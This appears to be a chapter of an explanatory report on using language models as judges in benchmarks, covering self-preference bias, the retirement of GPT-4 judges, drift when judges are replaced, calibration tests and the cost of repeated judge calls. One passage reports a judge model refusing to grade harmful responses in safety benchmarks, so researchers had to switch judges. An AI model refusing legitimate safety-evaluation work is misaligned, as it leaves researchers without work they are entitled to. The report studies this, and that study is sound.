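*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. GPT-4o played a human user, and several judges rated how human it sounded. On one scale from 0 to 1, the scores for identical conversations ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest. In a direct comparison with real users, GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to choose the imitation as more human, while Claude and Gemini showed no such tendency. The researchers suggest family preference as one explanation. But this comparison included only GPT-4o's imitations, so OpenAI's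 judges may favour any AI that imitates a person.

In the largest test of this kind, changing the judge had almost no effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with GPT-5.4 as both the judge and a contestant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a contestant, then graded the other nine contestants' stored answers. Across 437,508 calls, the two judges gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 percentage points higher under its own judgment than under Sonnet's, and it ranked first under both.

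GPT-5.4 may still slightly favour OpenAI models. The next-largest gain from its judging, 0.20 points, went to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while no other model gained more than 0.08. Differences this small don't matter in practice for a ranking. The audit also can't show whether Sonnet favours itself, because Sonnet did not regrade its own answers.

### Why an answer key leaves less room

The two judges in the cybersecurity audit had an easier job than those in ProactBench. About 85% of the audit's grading calls concerned multiple-choice questions, and the judge always received the correct answer, so it only had to identify which option the model had chosen and check whether it matched. It was told not to correct or improve the answer. A judge can still misread a rambling reply that mentions several options.

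Scoring ProactBench requires a judgment about value. In another of its conversations, a user preparing a design review mentions that a coordinator is away. GPT-5.5 suggested a log of unresolved coordination issues and got a partial pass, while Qwen3.5-397B warned that the absence could delay the schedule and got a full pass. The written criteria narrow the choice, but the judge still has to decide whether the log already deals with the risk, and judges with different training may reasonably disagree.

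The difference in scope can be put in numbers. If two judges agree on a share $a$ of the verdicts, each disagreement can move the score of an item by at most one point, so a model's average scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ under the two judges satisfy

$$|s_1 - s_2| \le 1 - a$$

In the cybersecurity audit, the two judges agreed on 99.68% of verdicts on GPT-5.4's own answers, so bias in either judge could have made their scores differ by at most 0.32 percentage points. In ProactBench, the other judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on only about 60 to 65% of verdicts, so their scores could differ by 35 points or more. Most disagreements cancel out, but a consistent bias toward one model family could affect far more verdicts in ProactBench than in the audit.

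The self-preference that Pombal, Rei and Martins found on verifiable criteria does not contradict this, because their judges had to check the criteria themselves, while the judges in the audit could compare each answer with a key. Agreement between judges does not prove that they are accurate, since models from different companies can make the same errors.

### Human voters and unequal access

Singh and colleagues found that large companies had advantages even on Chatbot Arena, whose anonymous human voting seems to avoid the conflict of interest. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 companies and institutions, and traced the advantages to the way the organisers ran the site.

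Some companies could test many unpublished versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, Google tested ten in the same three months, and academic laboratories tested none. Choosing the best of several scores inflates a ranking even if the versions are equally good, because scores vary by chance and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

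It is less clear how much a company could gain from testing more versions, because the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Access to data was also unequal. A company that connects its model to the site through an API sees the questions users ask it, and the experiment with the three training mixtures suggests how valuable those questions are. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all comparisons. For Reka, a small startup, the maximum was 3.3%. The organisers had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, although their official list of retired models had only 47. Open models were more likely to be removed than proprietary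 ones.

Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and began the investigation after one of them seemed to appear too rarely. This interest, which they disclose, is a reason for caution about their interpretation, but much of the evidence comes from public records of votes and rankings that others can check.

Replacing the judge model with people therefore moved power from the judge's owner to the site's organisers and the companies with the best access. This also matters for the GPT-4 benchmarks, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both cite their close match with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their judge is sound. If unequal access distorted the human ranking, a judge could match it closely and still be wrong. Whether this happened is unknown, because both benchmarks were compared with Chatbot Arena in spring 2024, while Singh and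 colleagues tracked private testing only from January to March 2025.

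## When the GPT-4 judges were retired

OpenAI shut down the judge used by AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard on 26 March 2026, and shut down MT-Bench's judge on 23 October. Nobody can now add a model to any of the three leaderboards under the original conditions, at least through OpenAI's standard API.

### Which snapshot ended when

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview. It records that this snapshot, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0125-preview shut down on 26 March 2026, six months after a first notice. A second notice, dated 22 April, listed gpt-4-1106-preview again, along with gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo, for shutdown on 23 October.

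OpenAI retired the ordinary gpt-4-1106-preview snapshot in March, as a user noted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user took October as the end date for its fine-tuned versions, which customers had trained further on their own data. This fits OpenAI's list, which gives 23 October as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4 models, but OpenAI may also have repeated the name by mistake. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine BIT, confirms that the October shutdown went ahead.

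*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the default judges of four benchmarks, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) identifies the judge for the newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Benchmark | OpenAI judge | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| MT-Bench | gpt-4, an alias for gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
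| m-Arena-Hard (Arena-Hard in 23 other languages) | GPT-4o snapshots | 23 October 2026 or 14 January 2027, depending on the snapshot |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | GPT-4.1, as an alternative to Google's Gemini 2.5 | 14 January 2027 |

MT-Bench had probably changed judges long before October. Its code specifies only "gpt-4", and OpenAI announced a successor to the original gpt-4-0314 in June 2023, the month MT-Bench appeared. The first published scores therefore probably came from gpt-4-0314 and later ones from gpt-4-0613, even though nobody had edited the benchmark. *RLBFF* (2025), a study of training models on feedback, deliberately used a different version, gpt-4-0125-preview, as its MT-Bench judge.

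OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdowns, half the minimum it promised, and its schedule lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

### What remains reproducible

GPT-4's old verdicts are still available where someone saved them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* contains GPT-4's judgments of 72 models on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The *AlpacaEval* package includes precomputed leaderboards and reuses a saved verdict when the same instruction and pair of answers come up again. Both benchmarks also compare new models with saved answers from a GPT-4 model, which can still be used without calling that model again.

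With saved verdicts, researchers can recalculate a leaderboard to check its arithmetic, look for errors in individual judgments or try out a new correction for answer length. But they can't score a new chatbot, test a different judging prompt or rerun the retired judge to see how often its verdicts change.

Some customers may still be able to use the old models. OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown. Microsoft's Azure service also sells OpenAI models and keeps its own retirement calendar, according to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, a vendor's article on later shutdowns. But a judge that only some customers can use is of limited value for a public benchmark, because other people can't check the results.

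OpenAI has also been closing Evals, the platform customers used to run their evaluations. It became read-only on 31 October 2026, with the dashboard, API and associated graders due to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI directs users to another tool, Promptfoo.

### How much changes with a new judge

OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for both GPT-4 judges, but it is a different judge, and a substitute may not support the same method. For example, AlpacaEval 2.0 calculates its preferences from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible replies. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide those probabilities, so a researcher who switched to it would also have to change the scoring.

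A fair measure of the damage has to allow for the same judge giving different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke took saved answers from two OpenAI models to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and had the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 compare them three times on one day, at temperature 0. The total score barely changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100), but the verdict of win, tie or loss changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

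Yorke had also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges in an earlier experiment. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total changed by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the prompts changed outcome, about twice as many as when Yorke reran GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the total fell by 4 points and 35.0% of outcomes changed. Cohen's kappa, weighted to count small disagreements less, was 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1, 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Yorke ran each of the other judges only once, and their settings differed slightly, so these figures are less certain than those for GPT-4.1.

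A replacement can therefore be good enough to compare two systems and still give poor individual verdicts. That matters for anyone who uses the verdicts as training data or to flag single answers for a safety review. Close rankings are also unstable. When Yorke placed one of the two models on a leaderboard of 28, the three identical runs ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th.

In some tests, changing the judge makes little difference. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, used the open-weight QwQ-32B as its main judge and GPT-4o as a check, and the rankings were broadly the same. GPT-5 came tenth under both, with 23.4% and 23.5%. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but the middle of the ranking shifted, especially for visual work. The judges also used different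 parts of the scale, with weaker judges giving higher scores, and the paper warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

On the GPT-4 benchmarks, a new chatbot's score from GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't be ranked alongside old scores from GPT-4. A maintainer who wants a single ranking has to rejudge all the saved answers. Software from Lushtaku and colleagues can do this for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with almost any judge, but they caution that the resulting scores are not comparable with those on the published leaderboards.

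The choice of successor also decides which company gains the influence. Arena-Hard's documentation now recommends Gemini 2.5 as the judge for version 2.0. *RLBFF* followed that advice because GPT-4.1 had put OpenAI models in all top seven places. GPT-4.1 also rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, while voters on Chatbot Arena ranked the two 1st and 34th. But Google sells chatbots too, and Gemini now judges other Gemini models.

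### Three ways a replacement can differ

Zhang and Yang tested whether a newer judge is simply stricter, in which case a fixed adjustment would repair the scores. They used 348 machine learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, for which they had human reviewers' scores and lists of known defects. Neighbouring versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges scored the same proposals. Of the 14,882 judge calls, 13,646 went to these open-weight models, whose exact files the researchers had fixed, and 1,236 went to models behind an API.

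They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

$$s(x) = g\left(w \cdot z(x) + b\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and $w$ is the weight it gives to each. The constant $b$ makes the judge generally harsh or generous, and $g$ converts the result into a score. A new version can change any of these:

- **Origin.** If only $b$ changes, the judge becomes harsher or more generous towards everything by the same amount.
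- **Criterion direction.** If the balance of weights in $w$ changes, some proposals overtake others.
- **Resolution.** If $g$ becomes too flat, different proposals receive the same score.

Suppose the old judge gives soundness a weight of ¾ and novelty a weight of ¼. The table compares its scores for three invented proposals with the scores from three possible replacement judges.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | One point more generous | Weights swapped | Resolution lost |
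|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Subtracting one point from the more generous judge's scores restores 7, 5 and 7 exactly. No constant can correct the scores from the judge with swapped weights, because it puts Q above P and the old judge did the opposite. A more elaborate formula would also fail, because P and R both had 7 from the old judge but now have 5 and 7, so the old score alone can't predict the new one. The average is 6.3 under both judges, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. The scores from the judge that gives everything a 7 can't be corrected either, because they are the same for P, Q and R.

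Each of the three real updates came closest to a different one of these patterns. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, which is mostly a change of origin. Gemma 4 scored the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but scored the highest-rated ones 0.43 higher. Adding a single constant can't produce both changes, so this update changed the order.

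Unlike its predecessor, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's lists did. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the judge was working. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model's scores did not collapse when it judged code reviews, so a judge that passes a test on one task or prompt may still fail on another.

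Zhang and Yang also checked whether the new versions merely knew more about the research. When they gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical factual summaries of the proposals, the gap between versions barely changed. Expert-written summaries might have changed it more, but they didn't test any.

### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

To find out which kind of change has happened before a new judge goes into use, Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls. Both judges score a fixed set of items called anchors. In their experiment these were 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary submissions. The test then asks three questions in order:

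1. Has the resolution collapsed? If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or if sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? Calculate Kendall's tau between the two judges' rankings, and between two runs of each judge on its own. If the tau between the judges is lower than both of the others, judge everything again with the new version or keep the old one.
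3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions differ, calibrate, which means fitting a correction to the anchors and applying it to the other scores.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the better evidence comes from two pairs of models they tested later without changing the rule. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and the test indicated that calibration was needed. On the other 300 proposals, the two judges disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions before calibration and 19% after. The test also indicated that calibration was needed for two DeepSeek models, but nobody checked the result on more proposals.

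Calibration therefore has limited value even where the test supports using it, because it can correct the average score while leaving many individual decisions changed. Even for the two Qwen versions, whose difference was closest to a uniform shift in scores, a straight-line correction fitted to the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in the score differences across proposals. All three open-weight updates also reordered proposals more than repeat runs of the same version did. This might be acceptable for a leaderboard that reports averages, but not for a system that selects the best 30% of proposals, because moving every score up or down by the same amount doesn't change which proposals are selected.

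Anchors can also be misleading. Gemma 4 looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider set, a difference that may be due to chance.

The test also has to be run while the old judge is still available. For GPT-4, researchers can now use only items with saved verdicts. The second question requires two runs of the old judge, because with only one, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement with a successor comes from GPT-4's own inconsistency. Zhang and Yang's pairs were neighbouring versions from one developer, whereas a move from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol skips several generations and a move to Gemini changes the model family. They found that changing families was at least as disruptive as updating within one.

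### Newer judges are not reliably more accurate

A benchmark maintainer might accept a break in the scores if the new judge were clearly better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) looked for such gains by measuring judges' accuracy against human labels on four datasets. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax.

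On the three datasets that ask judges to choose between two answers, the researchers made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to trick judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. No judge came first on every dataset, so a maintainer can't pick the best successor from a general ranking.

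More accurate judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but even the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the researchers swapped the answers. The study covers only two model families and could have missed small real gains. It also compares accuracy rather than individual verdicts. Two releases can be equally accurate but err on different items, as Yorke's nearly unchanged total with Gemini suggests, so an update that doesn't improve accuracy may still do harm.

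Yang, Hou and Yang recommend that researchers report how many verdicts their program could read, what it did with the rest, and how often swapping the answers changed the result. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a score changed because of the judge or the software around it.

### Other ways to lose a judge

A judge can also become unusable while its owner still sells it. In *RSI Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, accessed through a service that doesn't retain data, scored seven benchmarks but refused to grade some of the harmful responses in two others, StrongREJECT and FORTRESS. The researchers switched to Mistral Medium 3.5 for those two. Safety evaluators are especially exposed to this problem because they have to show the judge the kind of text that its owner trains or instructs it to avoid.

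Terms of access can also exclude users. OpenAI requires separate approval for its biology model and some of its cybersecurity models. Even if such a model were the best judge in its field, people without approval could not repeat the evaluation. Customers have been able to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service since June 2026, but the selection varies by region.

Governments can cut off access faster than owners usually do. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Any benchmark that used one of them as its judge could not have scored new answers for 19 days. When an owner retires a model on a set date, researchers have time to run the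 old and new judges on the same anchors, but an order like this one may leave them none. Researchers who had already downloaded an open-weight judge could have kept working.

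## What several judge calls per item cost

A single call to a proprietary judge often costs a cent or two, but a careful evaluation may need dozens of calls on each item for each system tested.

### From one call to a full bill

The bill for an evaluation is

$$\text{bill} = N \times S \times k \times r \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

$N$ is the number of items, $S$ the number of systems under test, $k$ the number of verdicts on each system's answer to each item, and $r$ the average number of attempts per usable reply. The part in brackets is the price of one call, which is the tokens sent and received ($t$), each multiplied by its price ($p$).

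Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, evaluated technical support assistants that search company documents before answering. The judge reads the customer's case, the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and the assistant's reply, then gives eight scores, for qualities such as whether the reply reproduced commands and error codes correctly. A typical call sends 3,000 tokens and receives 400. The paper lists OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so the input costs 0.9 cents, the output 0.48 cents and the whole call about 1.4 cents.

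The researchers may have paid a different price, because they called their judge through Microsoft's Azure service. OpenAI is also due to retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027. At the September 2026 rates for GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same call would cost 1.0 cent. The table applies both models' prices to a larger, hypothetical evaluation. Each row adds one multiplier to the row above.

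| Evaluation | Calls | At the paper's GPT-4.1 price | At the GPT-6.1 Sol price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, judged once | 1,000 | $14 | $10 |
| Both answer orders | 2,000 | $28 | $20 |
| Five repeats of each | 10,000 | $138 | $100 |
| Three equally priced judges | 30,000 | $414 | $300 |
| Twenty systems | 600,000 | $8,280 | $6,000 |

A newer judge may also use more tokens, because many models reason before they reply and their owners charge for the reasoning. If GPT-6.1 Sol used 1,000 output tokens for reasoning, the price of each call would double.

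The choice of model affects cost even more. At the spring 2026 prices listed in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), the same support call would cost 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 cents with GPT-5.4 nano.

### What multiplies the calls

Picking the order at random for each item is cheaper than judging every pair in both orders. This spreads a judge's preference for one position evenly across the systems, but it can't correct any single verdict.

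Repeated sampling means asking the judge the same question several times, then averaging the scores or taking the majority verdict. Five separate requests cost five times as much as one. Some APIs can return several replies to one request and charge for the input only once. Lail and Markham estimate that eight scores collected this way cost five times as much as one. For the support call, five replies to one request would cost 3.3 cents, compared with 6.9 cents for five separate requests.

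Grading each criterion separately can multiply the calls further. The standard grader for HealthBench, the medical chat benchmark, makes one call per criterion, and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) kept this method for its mental health version. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, which average 11.4 criteria each, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Testing one model therefore takes about 57,000 calls.

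Chhabra and colleagues avoided the cost of separate calls by requesting all eight scores at once. Eight calls, each with the full 3,000 tokens of input, would cost 7.7 cents instead of 1.4. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also used a single call, in which judges scored four aspects of an AI agent's plan. With one judge, agreement with a reference scorer was 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points higher with this structured prompt than with a free-form one. With another judge and agent, the gain was smaller and became a slight loss on hard tasks. Users can therefore get separate scores without paying for separate calls, although the study did not test whether separate calls would have been more accurate.

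Using several judges or several wordings of the prompt multiplies the cost again. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three proprietary models about each of 59,960 pairs of answers to decide how much each pair should influence a model in training. Each model received three differently worded prompts per pair, which makes nine calls per pair, or about 540,000 in all. Even at a tenth of a cent per call, the labels would cost about $540.

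A judge has far more to read when the system under test is an agent that works through many steps. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The rubrics average 416 pass-or-fail requirements per paper. For every requirement, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric and the most relevant files from the agent's work. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens, or 120,000 per requirement.

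Preparing the rubric can also cost more than applying it. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model explored a software project and wrote a rubric for each programming task, at a median cost of 25 cents. Judging all the submissions for a task, typically 15, cost 8.4 cents. The rubric therefore costs much more per system for someone who tests one system than for a leaderboard that tests many.

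Failed calls add to the cost. If a share $q$ of calls returns a usable verdict and failures are random, a program needs an average of $1/q$ attempts per verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) found that $q$ ranged from 85.4% to 100% across 20 configurations of OpenAI models. For the least reliable, a small open-weight model, retries raised the price of 1,000 verdicts from 53 to 63 cents.

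Failures can cost more than this formula implies, because a failed reply may be unusually long. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in a pilot had no readable verdict, because the model kept generating text until it reached the 4,096-token limit. A very low reasoning allowance probably caused the problem, and requiring replies to follow a fixed data format almost eliminated it.

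These factors multiply quickly. Verma and colleagues began with 3,808 tasks, wrote each at three levels of difficulty, had five models attempt them and gave the responses to six judges. That makes 342,720 combinations, of which 321,648 produced valid results. The judges assessed each of these both with and without the correct answer.

### Measured bills

Several studies report what their judges cost, mostly by multiplying recorded token counts by list prices. Huang and colleagues had each of 20 judge configurations estimate five times how fully 100 software test scripts covered their requirements. Senior engineers had already scored the scripts out of 100. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had judges pass or fail 200 proofs that people had graded.

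*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, used a model on local hardware as its main judge and paid for 30,780 further judgments from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested 17 judges of very long videos on 630 pairs. One pass with all 17 judges cost $340.16, and every variation the researchers wanted to try required another pass.

| Study | One verdict covers | Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
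|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A software test script | GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | $0.45 |
| | | GPT-4o mini | $1.01 |
| | | GPT-5, high reasoning | $78.96 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | One criterion for a medical answer | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.93 |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* | A mathematical proof | GPT-OSS 120B | $1.60 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $35 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | $162 |
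| *PlaylistEval* | A pair in a long-video test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $130 |
| Starace and colleagues | One requirement for a replicated paper | o3-mini | about $160 |

Expensive judges were often no better than cheap ones. In the test-coverage study, GPT-4o mini's scores were off by 6.07 points on average. GPT-5 with high reasoning cost 78 times as much, and its scores were off by 6.16. The two are effectively tied, because GPT-5's error varied by 0.26 points between runs, although Huang and colleagues call the small model more accurate. On the proofs, GPT-OSS 120B agreed with people about pass or fail at least as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at a hundredth of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same with its default settings as with high reasoning, which cost four times as much.

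The cheapest judge can still be poor value. GPT-OSS 20B cost less than half as much as GPT-4o mini, but its average error was 16.8 points. PaperBench shows a similar pattern. Starace and colleagues compared judges with expert graders using the F1 score, which is 1 when a judge passes exactly what the experts pass.

| PaperBench judge | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | $0 | 0.49 |
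| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o mini did well on test scripts but poorly here, so researchers can't infer much about a judge's value in one task from its value in another. A researcher could use a small sample with trusted labels to find out whether a more expensive judge is worth the money.

Judging's share of the total budget also depends on the task. On PaperBench, running an agent for 12 hours costs about $400 per paper, so the $66 for grading is about a seventh of the total. *JHealthBench-L* spent $60.0 on commercial APIs, $43.7 of it on choosing and running judges and $16.3 on the answers.

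*JHealthBench-L* paid half the list price by using batch processing, in which the model's owner returns the replies later. At the same cost per verdict, a full HealthBench run would cost about $53 per model, though a different judge or longer conversations would change this estimate.

### Why one verdict may not be enough

Researchers pay for repeats because a judge can give different verdicts on the same item, as GPT-4.1 did when Yorke reran it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) took 29 tasks and had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare the same pair of answers 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. That share was about 5% or less for half the tasks but above 20% for eight of them.

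The average is high partly because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and ran the judges at temperature 1, which makes replies more random. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the flips may come from position bias. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, keeping the order and temperature fixed. Between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud platform could have reused some stored replies.

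The two studies define a flip differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Yagubyan counts verdicts in the minority, while Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge splits 43 to 7 over 50 trials, the first method gives a flip rate of 14%, but two runs picked at random disagree about 25% of the time.

As in Yorke's reruns, most flips cancelled out in the overall scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three and top five in all ten runs, although some neighbouring models lower down swapped places. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering a human ranking. But a noisy enough judge can still change the top places. With the two Claude Sonnet judges in Ayyagari's study, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the pairs of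 runs.

More repeats have limited value for a ranking because the choice of prompts also introduces chance. If scores vary between items with variance $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ and between repeats with variance $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$, a system's average over $N$ items with $R$ repeats each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{NR}$$

Judging the same items repeatedly reduces only the error from the judge's inconsistency, while judging more items also reduces the error from variation between items. With 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 items once therefore gives a more precise average than judging 200 items five times. Ayyagari's results are consistent with this. With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be reliable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited, and a perfectly consistent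 judge would have had the same problem.

Repeats are more useful when individual verdicts matter. In Yagubyan's study, a single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. It took three trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 trials were not enough for 95%.

Repeating the same judge call can't show how much a verdict depends on the prompt or the choice of judge. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 tasks.

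### Spending a fixed budget

Lail and Markham, researchers at Composo AI, tested which additions improve a judge's accuracy most for the money. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and passed only if the correct answer had the highest score. They tried scoring each answer several times and adding a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question. For maths, for example, the criterion was to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer.

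| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The added sentence costs almost nothing, so it is worth trying first. After that, the results support using several scores from a small model rather than one score from a large one. Three scores per answer gave about 70% of the benefit of eight. A scheme that sent only uncertain answers to a larger model did worse than scoring repeatedly with the small one.

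Some of the gain from repeats arises because the test counts a tie for first place as an error. GPT-5.4's scores tied for first on 20.4% of questions when it scored each answer once, but on only 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. Averages can take more values than whole numbers, so they tie less often even if the judgments are no better. The relative costs assume that the owner charges for the input only once per answer. Eight scores would cost more if each required a separate request.

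These tests gave every answer the same number of calls. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes making more calls for the items whose scores vary most, to minimise the largest error in any item's average score. The best allocation gives each item a number of calls proportional to the variance of its scores.

Suppose a researcher can make 100 judge calls to score ten items. The judge's scores have a variance of 0.1 on nine of the items and 4 on the tenth. If each item gets ten calls, the tenth item's average score has a standard error of $\sqrt{4/10}$, or 0.63. If the tenth item gets 82 calls and the others get two each, every item's average has a standard error of about 0.22.

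Their error bound generalises this example. With high probability, the largest error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\log\frac{4KB}{\delta}}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance for item $i$, $K$ the number of items, $B$ the total number of calls and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the bound depends on the total variance, so items on which the judge is consistent add little to it. It also shrinks only with the square root of the budget, which means that halving the error takes about four times as many calls.

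A user doesn't know the variances in advance, so the method begins with the same number of calls for every item and uses them to estimate each variance. Saha and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 answers and two small judges, drawing each new score from 30 they had already collected for that answer. They report that the method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation, but their detailed results support this in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality they tested. In those four, 50,000 calls under the new method gave a smaller worst error than 100,000 equally divided calls, while in the other four they gave a larger one.

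The method is also too expensive for many users, since its opening phase took about 20 calls per answer. Someone who can afford only five per answer would run out before the method could reallocate any. Yagubyan suggests a simpler procedure, with five to ten trials on every item and 20 to 50 on those where the verdicts disagree.

### Judges and human raters

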